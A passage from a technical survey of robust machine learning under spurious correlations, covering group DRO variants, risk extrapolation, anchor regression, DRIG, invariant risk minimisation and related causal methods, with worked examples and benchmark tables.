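Many datasets record where each example came from, such as the hospital or the year, even if they don't record the spurious attribute. These sources can serve as groups, but no mixture of them has a link between label and feature more extreme than those in the sources. Suppose the training data for the two-feature example come from two sources, with S matching the label 95% of the time in one and 85% in the other. The S-follower's errors are 5% and 15%, and the C-follower's error is 20% in both, so group DRO over these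 sources still selects the S-follower.

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, enlarge the set by allowing negative weights. Let R_k be the average loss on source k. The new objective is

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_k\lambda_k=1\\ \lambda_k\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\ \sum_k\lambda_kR_k=(1-K\lambda_{\min})\max_kR_k+\lambda_{\min}\sum_kR_k .$$

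Setting λ_min to zero gives group DRO. A negative λ_min rewards low loss on the worst source and penalises lower loss on the others, which pushes the losses closer together.

If λ_min = −a, the S-follower's worst-case error in the example is 15% plus 10a percentage points, while the C-follower's stays at 20%. The C-follower therefore has the lower worst-case error once a exceeds 0.5. At a = 7.5, the extrapolated distribution is the full reversal, in which S matches the label 10% of the time. Above a = 8.5, the distribution no longer describes a possible population, because the share of cases in which S matches the label would be negative. Like Stable Adversarial Learning, the method needs sources in which S matches the label at different rates.

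In practice, Krueger and colleagues found it simpler and more effective to penalise the variance of the losses:

$$\sum_kR_k+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_K).$$

They tested both versions on Colored MNIST, whose two training sources differ in how often colour matches the label. Test accuracy was 68.7% with the variance penalty and 66.1% with negative weights, close to the 66.9% of invariant risk minimisation, which the next section explains. ERM scored 17.1%. Group DRO over the two sources scored 22.3%, because colour predicts the label better than the digit does in every mixture of the two sources. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.0%.

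The variance penalty also lowered training accuracy to 71.5%, compared with 88.9% for group DRO. This loss was necessary because colour was the better predictor in the training data.

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned on the test set to get some of these scores. They also ran tests in a benchmark suite called DomainBed, and the advantage disappeared there when they chose models using only data from the training sources. On that suite's version of Colored MNIST, the variance penalty scored 52.1% and ERM scored 52.0%. The penalty's results on three collections of ordinary images were also within a percentage point of ERM's.

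Equal losses are a sensible goal only if the sources are equally difficult. If one hospital's diagnoses are noisier than another's, a model that uses only core features has a higher loss at the noisier hospital, and the variance penalty can make it do worse at the other. Krueger and colleagues found that their penalty performed poorly on simulated data of this kind. It did better when the mix of inputs also differed between sources, and it beat invariant risk minimisation on all three versions of Colored MNIST they made with different mixes of classes, digits or shades of colour.

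They also prove that equal losses can identify causes. In a linear structural causal model, suppose that for every input, the sources include three interventions that set it to different constants. Then the only linear predictor with the same squared error in every source is the one that uses the true causal coefficients. For any other predictor, the error is a quadratic function of the constant, and a quadratic can take the same value at no more than two points. But requiring equal losses can discard useful features. In the two-feature example, the label causes both features, so with interventions on both, the equal-error predictor ignores C as well as S.

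### Shifts within a group

Group DRO assumes that each group looks the same at test as in training, which is doubtful for a group with 56 examples. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, let the adversary change the groups themselves as well as their shares:

$$\mathcal{U}=\Big\{\sum_kq_kQ_k:\ W_\infty(Q_k,P_k)\le\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_k}}\ \text{for every }k\Big\},$$

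where the shares q_k are unrestricted and n_k is the number of training examples in group k. The distance W_∞ limits how far any single example may move, whereas the Wasserstein distances in earlier sections limit an average. Jo and colleagues measure movement in the network's last hidden layer, which represents an image's content better than raw pixels do, and they don't let the adversary change labels. A group with a hundredth as many examples gets a radius ten times as large.

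The exact worst case is hard to compute, so the method minimises an upper bound on it. This bound lets the adversary move the hidden features to any point within the radius, even one that no real image would produce. The algorithm adds one step to Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm. After drawing an example, it moves the example's hidden features in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls them back within the radius if they leave it. It then updates the group weights and the model using the moved features.

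For two classes, the final layer is linear in the hidden features, with weight vector w. Moving the features by up to ε_k lowers the log-odds of the correct class by up to ε_k‖w‖. Because ε_k is larger for smaller groups, the method requires a larger margin for them. Within each group it treats all directions alike, so the adversary can also attack core features. Letting the group shares vary addresses the spurious attribute, and keeping the radius small limits the damage to other features.

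Jo and colleagues tested this by changing only the minority group between training and test. In Colored MNIST, they rotated that group's digits by 90° at test. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds at test. In CelebA, the blond men wore glasses only at test. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The unshifted Waterbirds results use corrected labels because the original dataset mislabelled three landbird species as waterbirds.

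| Dataset | Group DRO, no shift | Hierarchical, no shift | Group DRO, shifted | Hierarchical, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 73.1% | 73.6% | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | 94.1% | 95.1% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 90.4% | 59.8% | 72.1% |

Three other methods that use group labels also did worse than the hierarchical set on all three shifted datasets. The best of them scored 60.6% on CelebA. Adding glasses to one small group removed much of group DRO's advantage, and the hierarchical set recovered only part of it.

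The first column also shows how much the choice of groups matters. Group DRO reached 73.1% accuracy on Colored MNIST with groups based on label and colour, but only 22.3% in the tests by Krueger and colleagues, where the groups were the two sources. The two experiments measure accuracy differently, but a gap this large is consistent with the calculation for the two-feature example.

### Using unlabelled data from the target

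Sometimes the analyst has inputs from the place where the model will be used, but no labels. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, use these inputs to fix P(X) and let the adversary mix only the sources' conditional distributions:

$$\mathcal{U}=\Big\{(Q_X,\,Q_{Y|X}):\ Q_{Y|X}=\sum_k\gamma_kP_k(Y\mid X)\Big\}.$$

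Here Q_X is the target's input distribution, and the weights γ_k are non-negative and sum to 1. If every source has the same input distribution as the target, this is ordinary group DRO over the sources.

For a classifier whose log-odds are linear in the inputs, the cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

$$\sum_k\gamma_k\,\theta^\top\mu_k+S(\theta).$$

The term S(θ) depends only on the target's inputs. The vector μ_k measures how strongly each class is associated with each input feature when source k's labelling rule is applied to the target's inputs. Nobody observes that combination, so Guo and colleagues estimate μ_k in two stages. They fit a classifier to source k and apply it to the target's inputs. They then correct its bias using the gaps between actual and predicted labels in source k, giving more weight to inputs that are more common in the target. The Mirror Prox algorithm uses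 these estimates to find θ and γ. It takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and uses them to step from the original point. This reduces oscillation between the model and the adversary.

In a simulation with two sources, the first source's share of the training data ranged from 10% to 90%. Conditional group DRO had a lower worst-case loss than group DRO and ERM at every share, while ERM's result depended heavily on the mix. This is encouraging but expected, since the loss measured is the same worst case that conditional group DRO minimises.

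Mixing conditional distributions can weaken a core feature's link to the label. Suppose the two sources are the training and test distributions of the two-feature example, and the target is an equal mixture of them. In the target, C is right 80% of the time at every input. But conditional group DRO gives a source the same weight at every input, and an equal mixture of the two conditional distributions makes C right only 64% of the time. A mixture of the full joint distributions avoids this because each source counts for more at the inputs it produces more often. The conditional set therefore excludes the true target. Conditional group DRO still ranks the C-follower first, with a worst-case error of 36% against 83% for the S-follower, but its guarantee for C is much weaker than group DRO's 20%. The method suits cases in which the target's labelling rule is a fixed blend of the sources' rules.

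### When a group is missing

Group DRO also needs labelled examples from every group. Suppose the training data in the two-feature example contain no cases with Y = +1 and S = −1. A classifier can then predict −1 whenever S is −1 and follow C otherwise. This classifier is always wrong on the missing group, but its worst error on the other three groups is 20%, the same as the C-follower's, and its average error on them is lower.

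Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, studied this problem on the three image benchmarks. They trained on three groups and used the minority group as an unlabelled target. Their ambiguity set combines a mixture of conditional distributions with a small movement of the target's inputs:

$$Q_{Y|X}=\sum_k\beta_k\hat P_k(Y\mid X),\quad \|\beta-\bar\beta\|_2\le\epsilon_2,\quad W_\infty(Q_X,\hat P_X)\le\epsilon_1.$$

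P̂_X is the sample of target inputs, β̄ is a set of reference weights, and movement again happens in a network's feature space. The movement matters most when there are few target inputs, as with the 56 images in Waterbirds.

These experiments had only one source, so Kim and colleagues drew ten random sub-samples from it and treated them as separate sources. By chance, the sub-samples contain the groups in different proportions. After learning features from all the source data, the method fits a simple classifier to each sub-sample. It then repeats four steps:

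1. Draw a target input and give it a provisional label by averaging the ten classifiers' probabilities with weights β.
2. Move the input's features within the permitted distance to raise the loss.
3. Increase the weights of the classifiers whose labels the current model predicts worst.
4. Update the model on the moved features and the new provisional label.

The table gives accuracy on the target group. "Best adaptation method" is the highest score on each dataset among nine existing methods that use unlabelled target data.

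| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| Best adaptation method | 59.0% | 31.8% | 4.4% |
| Group DRO on three groups | 61.4% | 63.0% | 3.4% |
| Kim and colleagues | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| The same, tuned without target labels | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |
| Group DRO with the fourth group labelled | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are large, but each target group contains only one class, so a model that called every bird a waterbird would score 100% on the Waterbirds target. Judged by target accuracy alone, a gain there could come from better recognition of birds or from a greater tendency to answer "waterbird". Tuning on labelled target examples could reward that tendency, which may explain part of the difference between the two versions of the method.

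No method tested on Colored MNIST worked without labelled examples of the missing group. A likely reason is that the digit suggests the wrong class in 25% of cases, and every labelled image with the missing group's colour belongs to the other class. All ten classifiers can then agree on the wrong label, in which case no mixture of them can correct it.

### When some labels are wrong

Label noise affects group DRO as well as joint DRO. Suppose 10% of the labels in the two-feature example are flipped at random, and the analyst builds the groups from the recorded labels. Half of the cases in which S and the recorded label disagree are then real conflicts, and the other half are labelling mistakes. C matches the recorded label in only half of these cases overall, so the C-follower's worst-group error rises from 20% to 50%, no better than guessing.

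Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, replace the adversary with a fixed set of weights. Their method, POTER, uses a small validation set with correct labels and known groups, and does not need group labels for the training data. It has three stages:

1. Build a reference distribution from the validation examples, with most of the weight on minority groups.
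2. Find the cheapest way to transport the training data to the reference, separately within each class. The solution gives every training example a score f_i, which measures how much the transport cost would rise if that example had more weight.
3. Train once by minimising a weighted average loss, with weights proportional to exp(−f_i/τ), where τ controls how uneven they are.

Keeping the classes separate prevents landbirds on water from matching waterbirds on water just because the backgrounds are similar. If a landbird on land is mislabelled as a waterbird, it is compared with real waterbirds on land and gets little weight because its features are far from theirs. In the clean Waterbirds data, the two minority groups received about 6 and 10 times the average weight.

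With clean labels, POTER's worst-group accuracy was close to group DRO's, and it was much higher when the training labels were noisy. The comparison also includes AFR, which gives more weight to high-loss examples, and KNN-RAD, which tries to correct labels using neighbouring examples.

| Method | Waterbirds, no added noise | Waterbirds, 30% noise | CelebA, no added noise | CelebA, 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
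| Group DRO | 90.6% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 54.8% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 58.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

The gap was even larger when the noise affected only minority groups. With 60% of those groups' labels flipped, KNN-RAD fell to 7.5% on Waterbirds, while POTER scored 78.3%. On CelebA, KNN-RAD scored 63.7% and POTER scored 84.8%.

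POTER still needs someone to identify the spurious attribute, though only in the validation set. That set must also represent every group, and Jo and colleagues leave open the case where a group is missing entirely. Overlapping teams developed the hierarchical set, the adaptation method for missing groups and POTER, and they used the same three image benchmarks for all of them, so it is unclear how well the gains carry over to other kinds of data.

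## Shifts defined by a structural causal model

Group DRO protects a core feature by letting only the group shares change. A structural causal model can provide similar protection without groups. The analyst decides which of its equations the adversary may disturb and by how much, and the ambiguity set contains every distribution that those disturbances can produce. Ehyaei and colleagues' structural transport also keeps the equations fixed, but it penalises moving individual noise terms. Several of the methods below limit the variance of the disturbance instead, which makes the worst case easy to compute.

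### Adding noise to one equation

Take the two-feature example, treat the label as a number to forecast, and use a linear forecast f = aC + bS. The equation for the spurious feature was S := Y·N₂. Suppose the adversary may add a disturbance Δ to this equation and to no other. Δ has mean zero and variance at most v, and it is independent of everything else. The forecast error becomes Y − f − bΔ. Because Δ is independent of Y − f, the cross term averages to zero, and

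$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f-b\Delta)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f)^2\big]+b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

The adversary does best by using all the variance it is allowed, so the robust problem is

$$\min_{a,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-aC-bS)^2\big]+b^2v.$$

This is ridge regression with a penalty only on the spurious coefficient. The weight on C is not penalised because the adversary cannot change C. Solving for the weights gives b = 0.512/(0.770 + v) and a = 0.6 − 0.48b.

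| Noise variance v | Weight on C | Weight on S | Squared error in training | Squared error after S reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

This adversary can never produce the shift in the last column, because independent noise leaves the covariance between S and Y at 0.8, while the reversal changes it to −0.8. Training against the noise still helps, since a forecast that barely uses S loses little accuracy when S reverses. The weight on S shrinks gradually but never reaches zero. Training against the label-blind transport adversary removed S altogether at a finite budget because that adversary could coordinate the movement of S with the other inputs, which independent noise cannot do.

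Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, give a formula that covers any number of inputs. Let Y = β*ᵀX + ξ, where β* holds the direct causal effects of the inputs on Y, and let the adversary add an independent disturbance A to the inputs. A predictor βᵀX then has an error containing the extra term (β* − β)ᵀA, so its expected squared error rises by

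$$(\beta^*-\beta)^\top\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,(\beta^*-\beta).$$

S has no effect on Y, so its causal coefficient is zero and the formula reduces to b²v. If an input affects Y, disturbing it also moves Y. A prediction that uses the true causal coefficient moves by the same amount, so the disturbance adds nothing to its error.

### When the causal predictor has the best worst case

If the disturbances can grow without limit, any predictor whose coefficients differ from β* has an unbounded worst-case error. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, states the result for a set of environments that may change the inputs in any way. If the equation for Y and the distribution of its noise are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of Y's direct causes, then the predictor that uses only those causes minimises the worst-case squared error. The result rests on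 an observation made by the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943 that interventions elsewhere in the system do not change the relation between an outcome and its causes.

Hidden variables complicate this, because they can affect both the inputs and the outcome. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove a version that allows them. Let Y := f(X) + ξ, where ξ has mean zero and may depend on a hidden variable H that also affects X. Interventions can change X but not the equation for Y or the distribution of ξ. For any predictor g, the expected squared error under intervention i is

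$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]+2\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[\xi\,(f(X)-g(X))\big].$$

The causal function f has an error of E[ξ²] under every intervention. If at least one intervention in the set makes X independent of H, as a randomised experiment would, the last term is zero under that intervention. The error of g is then at least E[ξ²], so no predictor can have a lower worst-case error than f. The intervention need not be strong. Without such an intervention, the result still holds for linear models if the interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction, and the causal function is then the only solution.

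However, a core feature need not be a cause of the label. In the two-feature example, the label produces both C and S, so β* is zero for both and the causal predictor always forecasts zero. Its squared error is 1, compared with 0.64 for the forecast 0.6C. Ignoring both features is the right response if an adversary can disturb both equations without limit. If the adversary cannot disturb C's equation, it is better to use C and ignore only S.

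The minimax result also does not provide a way to find f. Christiansen and colleagues describe a model in which the scale of the hidden variable cannot be identified from the training data. If an intervention sets X to a multiple of that variable, X could vary by any amount, and the worst-case performance of any predictor except the causal one may be arbitrarily far from the best achievable. Interventions can also move the inputs outside their training range. Even if the data determine f perfectly within that range, a flexible class contains many functions that match f there but differ outside it. The analyst therefore has to assume how f extrapolates, for instance that it continues in a straight line.

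### Bounded shifts and changes to the outcome

Protection against unlimited shifts costs accuracy when the actual shifts are modest. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, give an example with one input:

$$X:=\varepsilon_x,\qquad Y:=2X+\varepsilon_y.$$

Both noise terms have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The causal coefficient, 2, gives a mean squared error of 1. The least-squares coefficient is 2.5 and gives a lower error, 0.75, because X also helps predict ε_y.

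If an independent disturbance with average square t is added to X, the causal predictor's error stays at 1 and the least-squares predictor's error becomes 0.75 + 0.25t. Least squares therefore has the lower error until t reaches 1, when the disturbance is as large as X's own variation. For a known t, the best coefficient is 2 + 1/(2 + 2t), which approaches the causal value of 2 as t grows but never equals it.

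Departing from the causal predictor is risky when shifts may be larger than expected. Christiansen and colleagues show that a predictor designed for one set of interventions does at least as well as the causal one, in the worst case, over any smaller set, but can do worse over a set that extends beyond the original. If a predictor's worst-case error is no higher than the causal function's, then under every intervention the average squared difference between the two is at most four times the variance of ξ.

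The causal predictor also loses its guarantee if something disturbs Y's equation. In another of Shen and colleagues' examples, the test environment adds correlated disturbances to the equations for X and Y, both scaled by a factor α. The causal predictor's squared error then grows by 0.030 for each unit of α. The error of a predictor with a coefficient of 2.12 would grow by only 0.021, because the disturbance to X helps predict the disturbance to Y. A hospital that changes how it defines a diagnosis could plausibly disturb Y's equation, and knowing the causes of the disease would not protect a model from that change.

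### Anchor regression and DRIG

Someone still has to decide which disturbances to allow and how large to make them. Two methods use differences within the training data to estimate the directions of the disturbances, but the analyst has to choose their size.

Anchor regression, from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, uses an observed variable A that influences the system without being influenced by it, such as the place or period in which someone collected the data. If W stands for X, Y and a hidden variable H stacked in one vector, Bühlmann's version of the model is

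$$W=BW+\varepsilon+MA,$$

where ε is noise, B holds the causal effects among the variables, and M holds the effects of the anchor. The anchor may act on Y and H directly, which the classical method of instrumental variables forbids. Let r = Y − bᵀX be the prediction error, and let P_A r be the part of it that the anchor predicts. Anchor regression minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-P_Ar)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_Ar)^2\big].$$

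This equals the worst-case squared error when the adversary replaces MA with Mδ, where δ is uncorrelated with ε and E[δδᵀ] is at most γE[AAᵀ], meaning that γE[AAᵀ] − E[δδᵀ] is positive semidefinite. The equality follows from the model's linearity, which makes r a weighted sum of the entries of ε + MA, with weights that depend on b and B. The anchor's contribution is P_A r. Replacing A with a δ up to γ times as large in mean square multiplies the mean square of that contribution by at most γ and does not change the rest.

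γ sets how much stronger the test shifts may be than the training ones, and M sets their directions. At γ = 1 the method is ordinary least squares, and as γ grows without limit it approaches the two-stage least squares used with instrumental variables. If the data are jointly Gaussian, γ also corresponds to a percentile of the squared error across values of the anchor, with γ = 3.84 for the 95th percentile.

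Anchor regression only learns from shifts in averages. If two hospitals have the same average for S but one measures it with much more noise, the anchor predicts nothing and the method learns nothing. Shen and colleagues' method, Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG), uses changes in variance too. It assumes a linear model with the same B in every environment e, while the noise ε_e may change, including the noise in Y's equation. Let R_e(b) be the expected squared error in environment e, let 0 be a reference environment, and let the weights ω_e sum to 1. The objective is

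$$R_0(b)+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e\big(R_e(b)-R_0(b)\big).$$

Write Σ_e for the matrix of second moments E[ε_e ε_eᵀ]. The objective equals the worst-case error over all test noise v that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\ \preceq\ \Sigma_0+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e(\Sigma_e-\Sigma_0).$$

The prediction error in environment e is uᵀε_e, where the vector u depends on b and B but is the same in every environment. Hence R_e = uᵀΣ_e u, and the objective is the same expression with Σ_e replaced by the right-hand side of the inequality. Since the training errors already incorporate u, the analyst can compute the worst case without knowing the causal graph.

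DRIG requires a reference environment whose noise is no larger than the noise in any other, in the same matrix sense. It can protect only against disturbances in directions where the environments differ. With two environments, anchor regression covers at most two directions, while DRIG covers every direction if the non-reference environment disturbs every variable. The two methods coincide when environments differ only in their averages.

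A one-input example from Shen and colleagues shows the effect of these choices. Half the training data come from the reference environment and half from an environment where X receives an independent disturbance with mean 0.5 and variance 1. The average square of that disturbance is therefore 1.25. The table gives the squared error at test with no disturbance, and with disturbances whose average square is 2.5 times and 10 times that of the training disturbance.

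| Method | Coefficient on X | No shift | 2.5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, reference only | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.53 | 3.88 |
| Least squares, pooled | 2.31 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 1.97 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 2.24 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Group DRO | 2.22 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| DRIG, γ = 5 | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Causal predictor | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

DRIG with γ = 5 is the best linear predictor for the middle shift because it was set up for exactly that shift. Anchor regression accounts only for the change in the mean of X, which is a fifth of the disturbance here. Group DRO minimises the larger of the losses in the two training environments and has no parameter for protecting against stronger shifts.

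As γ grows without limit, DRIG recovers the causal coefficients if the environments disturb the inputs in every direction but do not disturb Y or the hidden variables. Otherwise it converges to other values, such as 2.12 in the example with a disturbed outcome, but its worst-case guarantee still holds. Data on the target can help to choose γ. Without them, the analyst has to use judgement, as when choosing the radius of a Wasserstein ball.

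### Shifts in directions that training never showed

Both guarantees cover only shifts in directions that varied in training. Kostin and colleagues ask how much robustness is achievable when the test shift includes other directions. Many sets of causal coefficients then fit the training data equally well, each implying a different worst case, and the paper takes the worst of these.

For a single unseen direction the answer is easy to derive from the formula for added noise. A disturbance of variance v there costs (β* − b)²v, where b is the predictor's weight in that direction and β* is the unknown causal coefficient. If all the analyst knows is that β* lies between −c and c, the least favourable value has the opposite sign to b, and the cost is

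$$v\,(c+|b|)^2.$$

Expanding the square gives the term 2c|b|, which is proportional to |b| and so penalises even a tiny weight. A large enough v therefore pushes the weight to exactly zero, whereas the b²v penalty only shrinks it. Suppose that in the two-feature example the analyst knows only that the causal coefficient of S is at most 0.5 in absolute value. The best weight on S then reaches zero at v = 1.02. An analyst who knew that S had no effect on the label would still give it a weight of 0.29 at that v.

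Removing S does not make a predictor safe from shifts, because S may causally affect the label. The term vc² remains in every predictor's error, so the lowest achievable error keeps growing with v. The error of anchor regression or least squares generally grows faster. If all the test shifts are in new directions, the errors of these two methods grow at the same rate, and anchor regression has no advantage over least squares.

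Having to bound the causal coefficients in advance is a drawback, but the approach did well on gene-expression data. Kostin and colleagues set up 28 prediction problems, each with one target gene and three related genes as inputs. They trained on undisturbed cells and cells with one of the three input genes knocked out. When the test cells had the same knockout, anchor regression and DRIG did best. As the share of test cells with other knockouts rose, the existing methods fell further behind the one that allowed for shifts in unseen directions.

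### Invariant risk minimisation

The linear methods can't be applied directly to photographs, because nobody has a list of variables to write equations for. Invariant risk minimisation, introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, was an influential attempt to solve this problem. It looks for a representation of the input on which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. In the two-feature example, C meets this condition but S doesn't, because S matches the label 95% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other.

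That problem is hard to solve exactly with a neural network, so the practical version adds a penalty on the gradient of each environment's loss. Kamath and colleagues found that the penalised version can choose a predictor that relies on the spurious feature, even with unlimited data and in the two-bit model behind the two-feature example. Kostin and colleagues note that invariance-based methods often do no better than ERM, and often fail in new environments if the training environments do not identify the invariant predictor. The idea led to many other papers and methods, including the risk extrapolation method described earlier, but its guarantees depend on environments that differ in the right ways.

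### Does the label cause the features?

Veitch and colleagues avoid the need for several environments by naming the attribute that should not matter. Call it Z, for instance the sentiment of a product review, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed had Z been z, with everything else the same. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if

$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z,z'.$$

Each causal structure implies a pattern of independence detectable in ordinary data, even though nobody observes both versions of a review. The pattern depends on the direction of causation.

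If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a star rating, the part of the text that Z doesn't affect is related to Z only through the label. Once the label is known, it says nothing more about Z. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

$$f(X)\perp Z\mid Y.$$

If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, things change. Take the earlier example of confounding, in which book reviews are both more upbeat and more likely to attract votes. The relevant part of the text is then independent of Z overall, so the condition is

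$$f(X)\perp Z.$$

Conditioning on the label would spoil this. A poorly written review that still collected many votes is probably a book review, and so probably upbeat. Among reviews with the same label, quality and sentiment are therefore related. (If the link comes from selection instead, and is purely spurious, the conditional version applies to this direction too.)

The wrong constraint can be worse than none. In the two-feature example, the label causes both features. The C-follower satisfies the conditional version with Z = S because C and S are independent given Y, but it violates the unconditional version because C agrees with S 74% of the time. The only predictors that satisfy the unconditional version depend solely on whether C and S agree. Agreement gives no information about the label, so no predictor that satisfies this version is more accurate than a coin toss.

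Veitch and colleagues enforce either condition with a penalty on the distance between the distributions of predictions for different values of Z. To test it, they attached a meaningless marker to the words "the" and "a" in some reviews, correlated the marker with the star rating, and then switched it on or off. With the conditional penalty, which suits this structure, switching the marker changed the predicted label in 1.4% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the best result with the other penalty. In another test, they swapped positive and negative adjectives in reviews whose product category was the label. The mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the swap than it was with no penalty.

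Satisfying the independence condition doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance, which concerns individual texts rather than distributions. Invariance can also exclude useful information. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which are more helpful, but an invariant predictor does not use that detail because sentiment affects it.

The connection with DRO is a minimax result about an adversary who can change the confounding or selection that links Z to the label, but not the causal structure or the overall frequency of each label. The invariant predictor with the lowest training loss is minimax against this adversary if the association is purely spurious and every observed value of Z occurs with more than one label. When the text causes the label and the link comes from confounding, the effects on the label must also be additive.

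### Synthetic environments from a single dataset

Counterfactual invariance needs one dataset plus a record of the suspect attribute. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, try to do without the record as well. (This is not the team that developed causal-transport DRO.) Their assumption is about the outcome's equation:

$$Y:=g_0(X)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\perp g_0(X),$$

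where ε has mean zero. The noise has to be independent of the causal prediction g₀(X), but it can be related to other parts of X. The inputs may therefore include effects of Y, so long as g₀ does not use them.

Under this assumption, the causal predictor's average squared error is the same whether it predicts a high value or a low one. Predictors that lean on an effect of Y often lack this property. In the simplest simulation,

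$$X_1=Z,\qquad Y=2Z+\varepsilon_Y,\qquad X_2=\tfrac12Y+\varepsilon_{ch},$$

where Z is standard normal, ε_Y is always close to 2 or −2, and ε_ch is always close to 1.5 or −1.5. X₁ is the cause and X₂ the spurious effect. The causal predictor 2X₁ has an average squared error of about 4.0 at every prediction. Least squares, which also uses X₂, has an average squared error of about 3.1 when it predicts 0 and about 2.1 when it predicts 4. Very high predictions tend to occur when both noise terms are positive, and in that case they largely cancel out in the error.

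To detect such variation, Yang and colleagues reweight the data by a function of the prediction g(X). Each reweighting is a synthetic environment with a new mix of inputs and the same P(Y|X). The predictor's error stays the same in all of them exactly when its average squared error is constant across predictions. It is enough to check environments that keep only the examples with predictions below some cut-off s. With R = (Y − g(X))², the Cramér–von Mises (CvM) penalty adds up the discrepancies:

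$$T(g)=\int\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\mathbf 1\{g(X)\le s\}\big]-\mathbb{E}[R]\;P(g(X)\le s)\Big)^2\,dP_g(s),$$

where P_g is the distribution of the predictions. For each s, the bracket compares the error that has accumulated below the cut-off with what would have accumulated if the error were spread evenly. Training minimises E[R] + λT(g).

This objective has an exact worst-case form. Let U be the rank of an example's prediction, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The adversary picks a function h of the rank, with h(1) = 0, and gives each example the weight w_h = 1 + h(U) − ∫h. Then

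$$\mathbb{E}[R]+\lambda T(g)=\sup_h\Big\{\mathbb{E}[w_hR]-\frac{1}{4\lambda}\int_0^1h'(u)^2\,du\Big\}.$$

The adversary pays more for weights that change sharply with the rank, and a larger λ lowers the price.

### How changing only the inputs can reveal a cause

The earlier proof about covariate-only DRO seems to rule this out, because changing only P(X) never changes the best predictor.

The adversary here isn't limited to real populations, because the weights w_h can be negative, and with a large λ they often will be. Negative weights let the adversary raise the objective through low errors as well as high ones, so the objective penalises uneven error itself. In the simulation, no genuine reweighting along the least-squares predictions could raise the least-squares error above about 3.1, while the causal predictor's error is 4.0 throughout. Least squares therefore has the lower worst-case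 error over those populations, but it does worse on the objective at large λ because its error is uneven. Yang and colleagues prove that the worst-case form is exact for genuine populations when λ is at most 1/(4√T(g)), and that beyond this it may only be an upper bound.

The information about causes therefore comes from the assumption on Y's equation. Reweighting the inputs is a way to look for uneven error, which is evidence that a predictor is not the causal one. The robustness theorem covers only changes to P(X). Finding g₀ protects against a change in how X₂ depends on Y, because g₀ doesn't use X₂.

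Finding g₀ takes one more assumption, since other predictors can have even errors too. The paper requires every such predictor g to be uncorrelated with the noise, E[g(X)ε] = 0. Its expected squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)+\mathbb{E}\big[(g_0(X)-g(X))^2\big],$$

which is smallest at g = g₀. Hidden confounding can break this condition, and a single dataset can't test it. The paper does offer a test of whether a given predictor's error is even, but passing it does not make a predictor causal.

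Jointly Gaussian data always violate the condition when the least-squares predictor differs from the causal one. The least-squares error is independent of all the inputs, so it is perfectly even and the penalty is zero. Least squares also has the lowest average error, so the method selects it at every λ. The simulation therefore uses noise with two peaks. The method also cannot work on the two-feature example, because neither feature causes the label and there is no causal prediction to find.

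The method worked well with linear models when the assumptions held. The table gives the average squared error in the simulation when only the equation for X₂ changes at test time.

| | No shift | Sign of X₂'s link to Y flips | Link doubles, noise triples | Link flips and doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.86 | 9.17 | 8.93 | 13.86 |
| CvM penalty, λ = 10⁶ | 4.01 | 4.03 | 4.02 | 4.01 |

Neural networks recovered the causal function less completely. In a nonlinear simulation where the causal function's error was about 1, the highest error across three similar shifts was 5.01 for ERM and 2.30 at the best λ. The λ with the lowest worst-case error was at least ten times the values that brought the network closest to the causal function. Yang and colleagues have no rule for choosing λ from the training data.

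### Predicting gene expression after a knockdown

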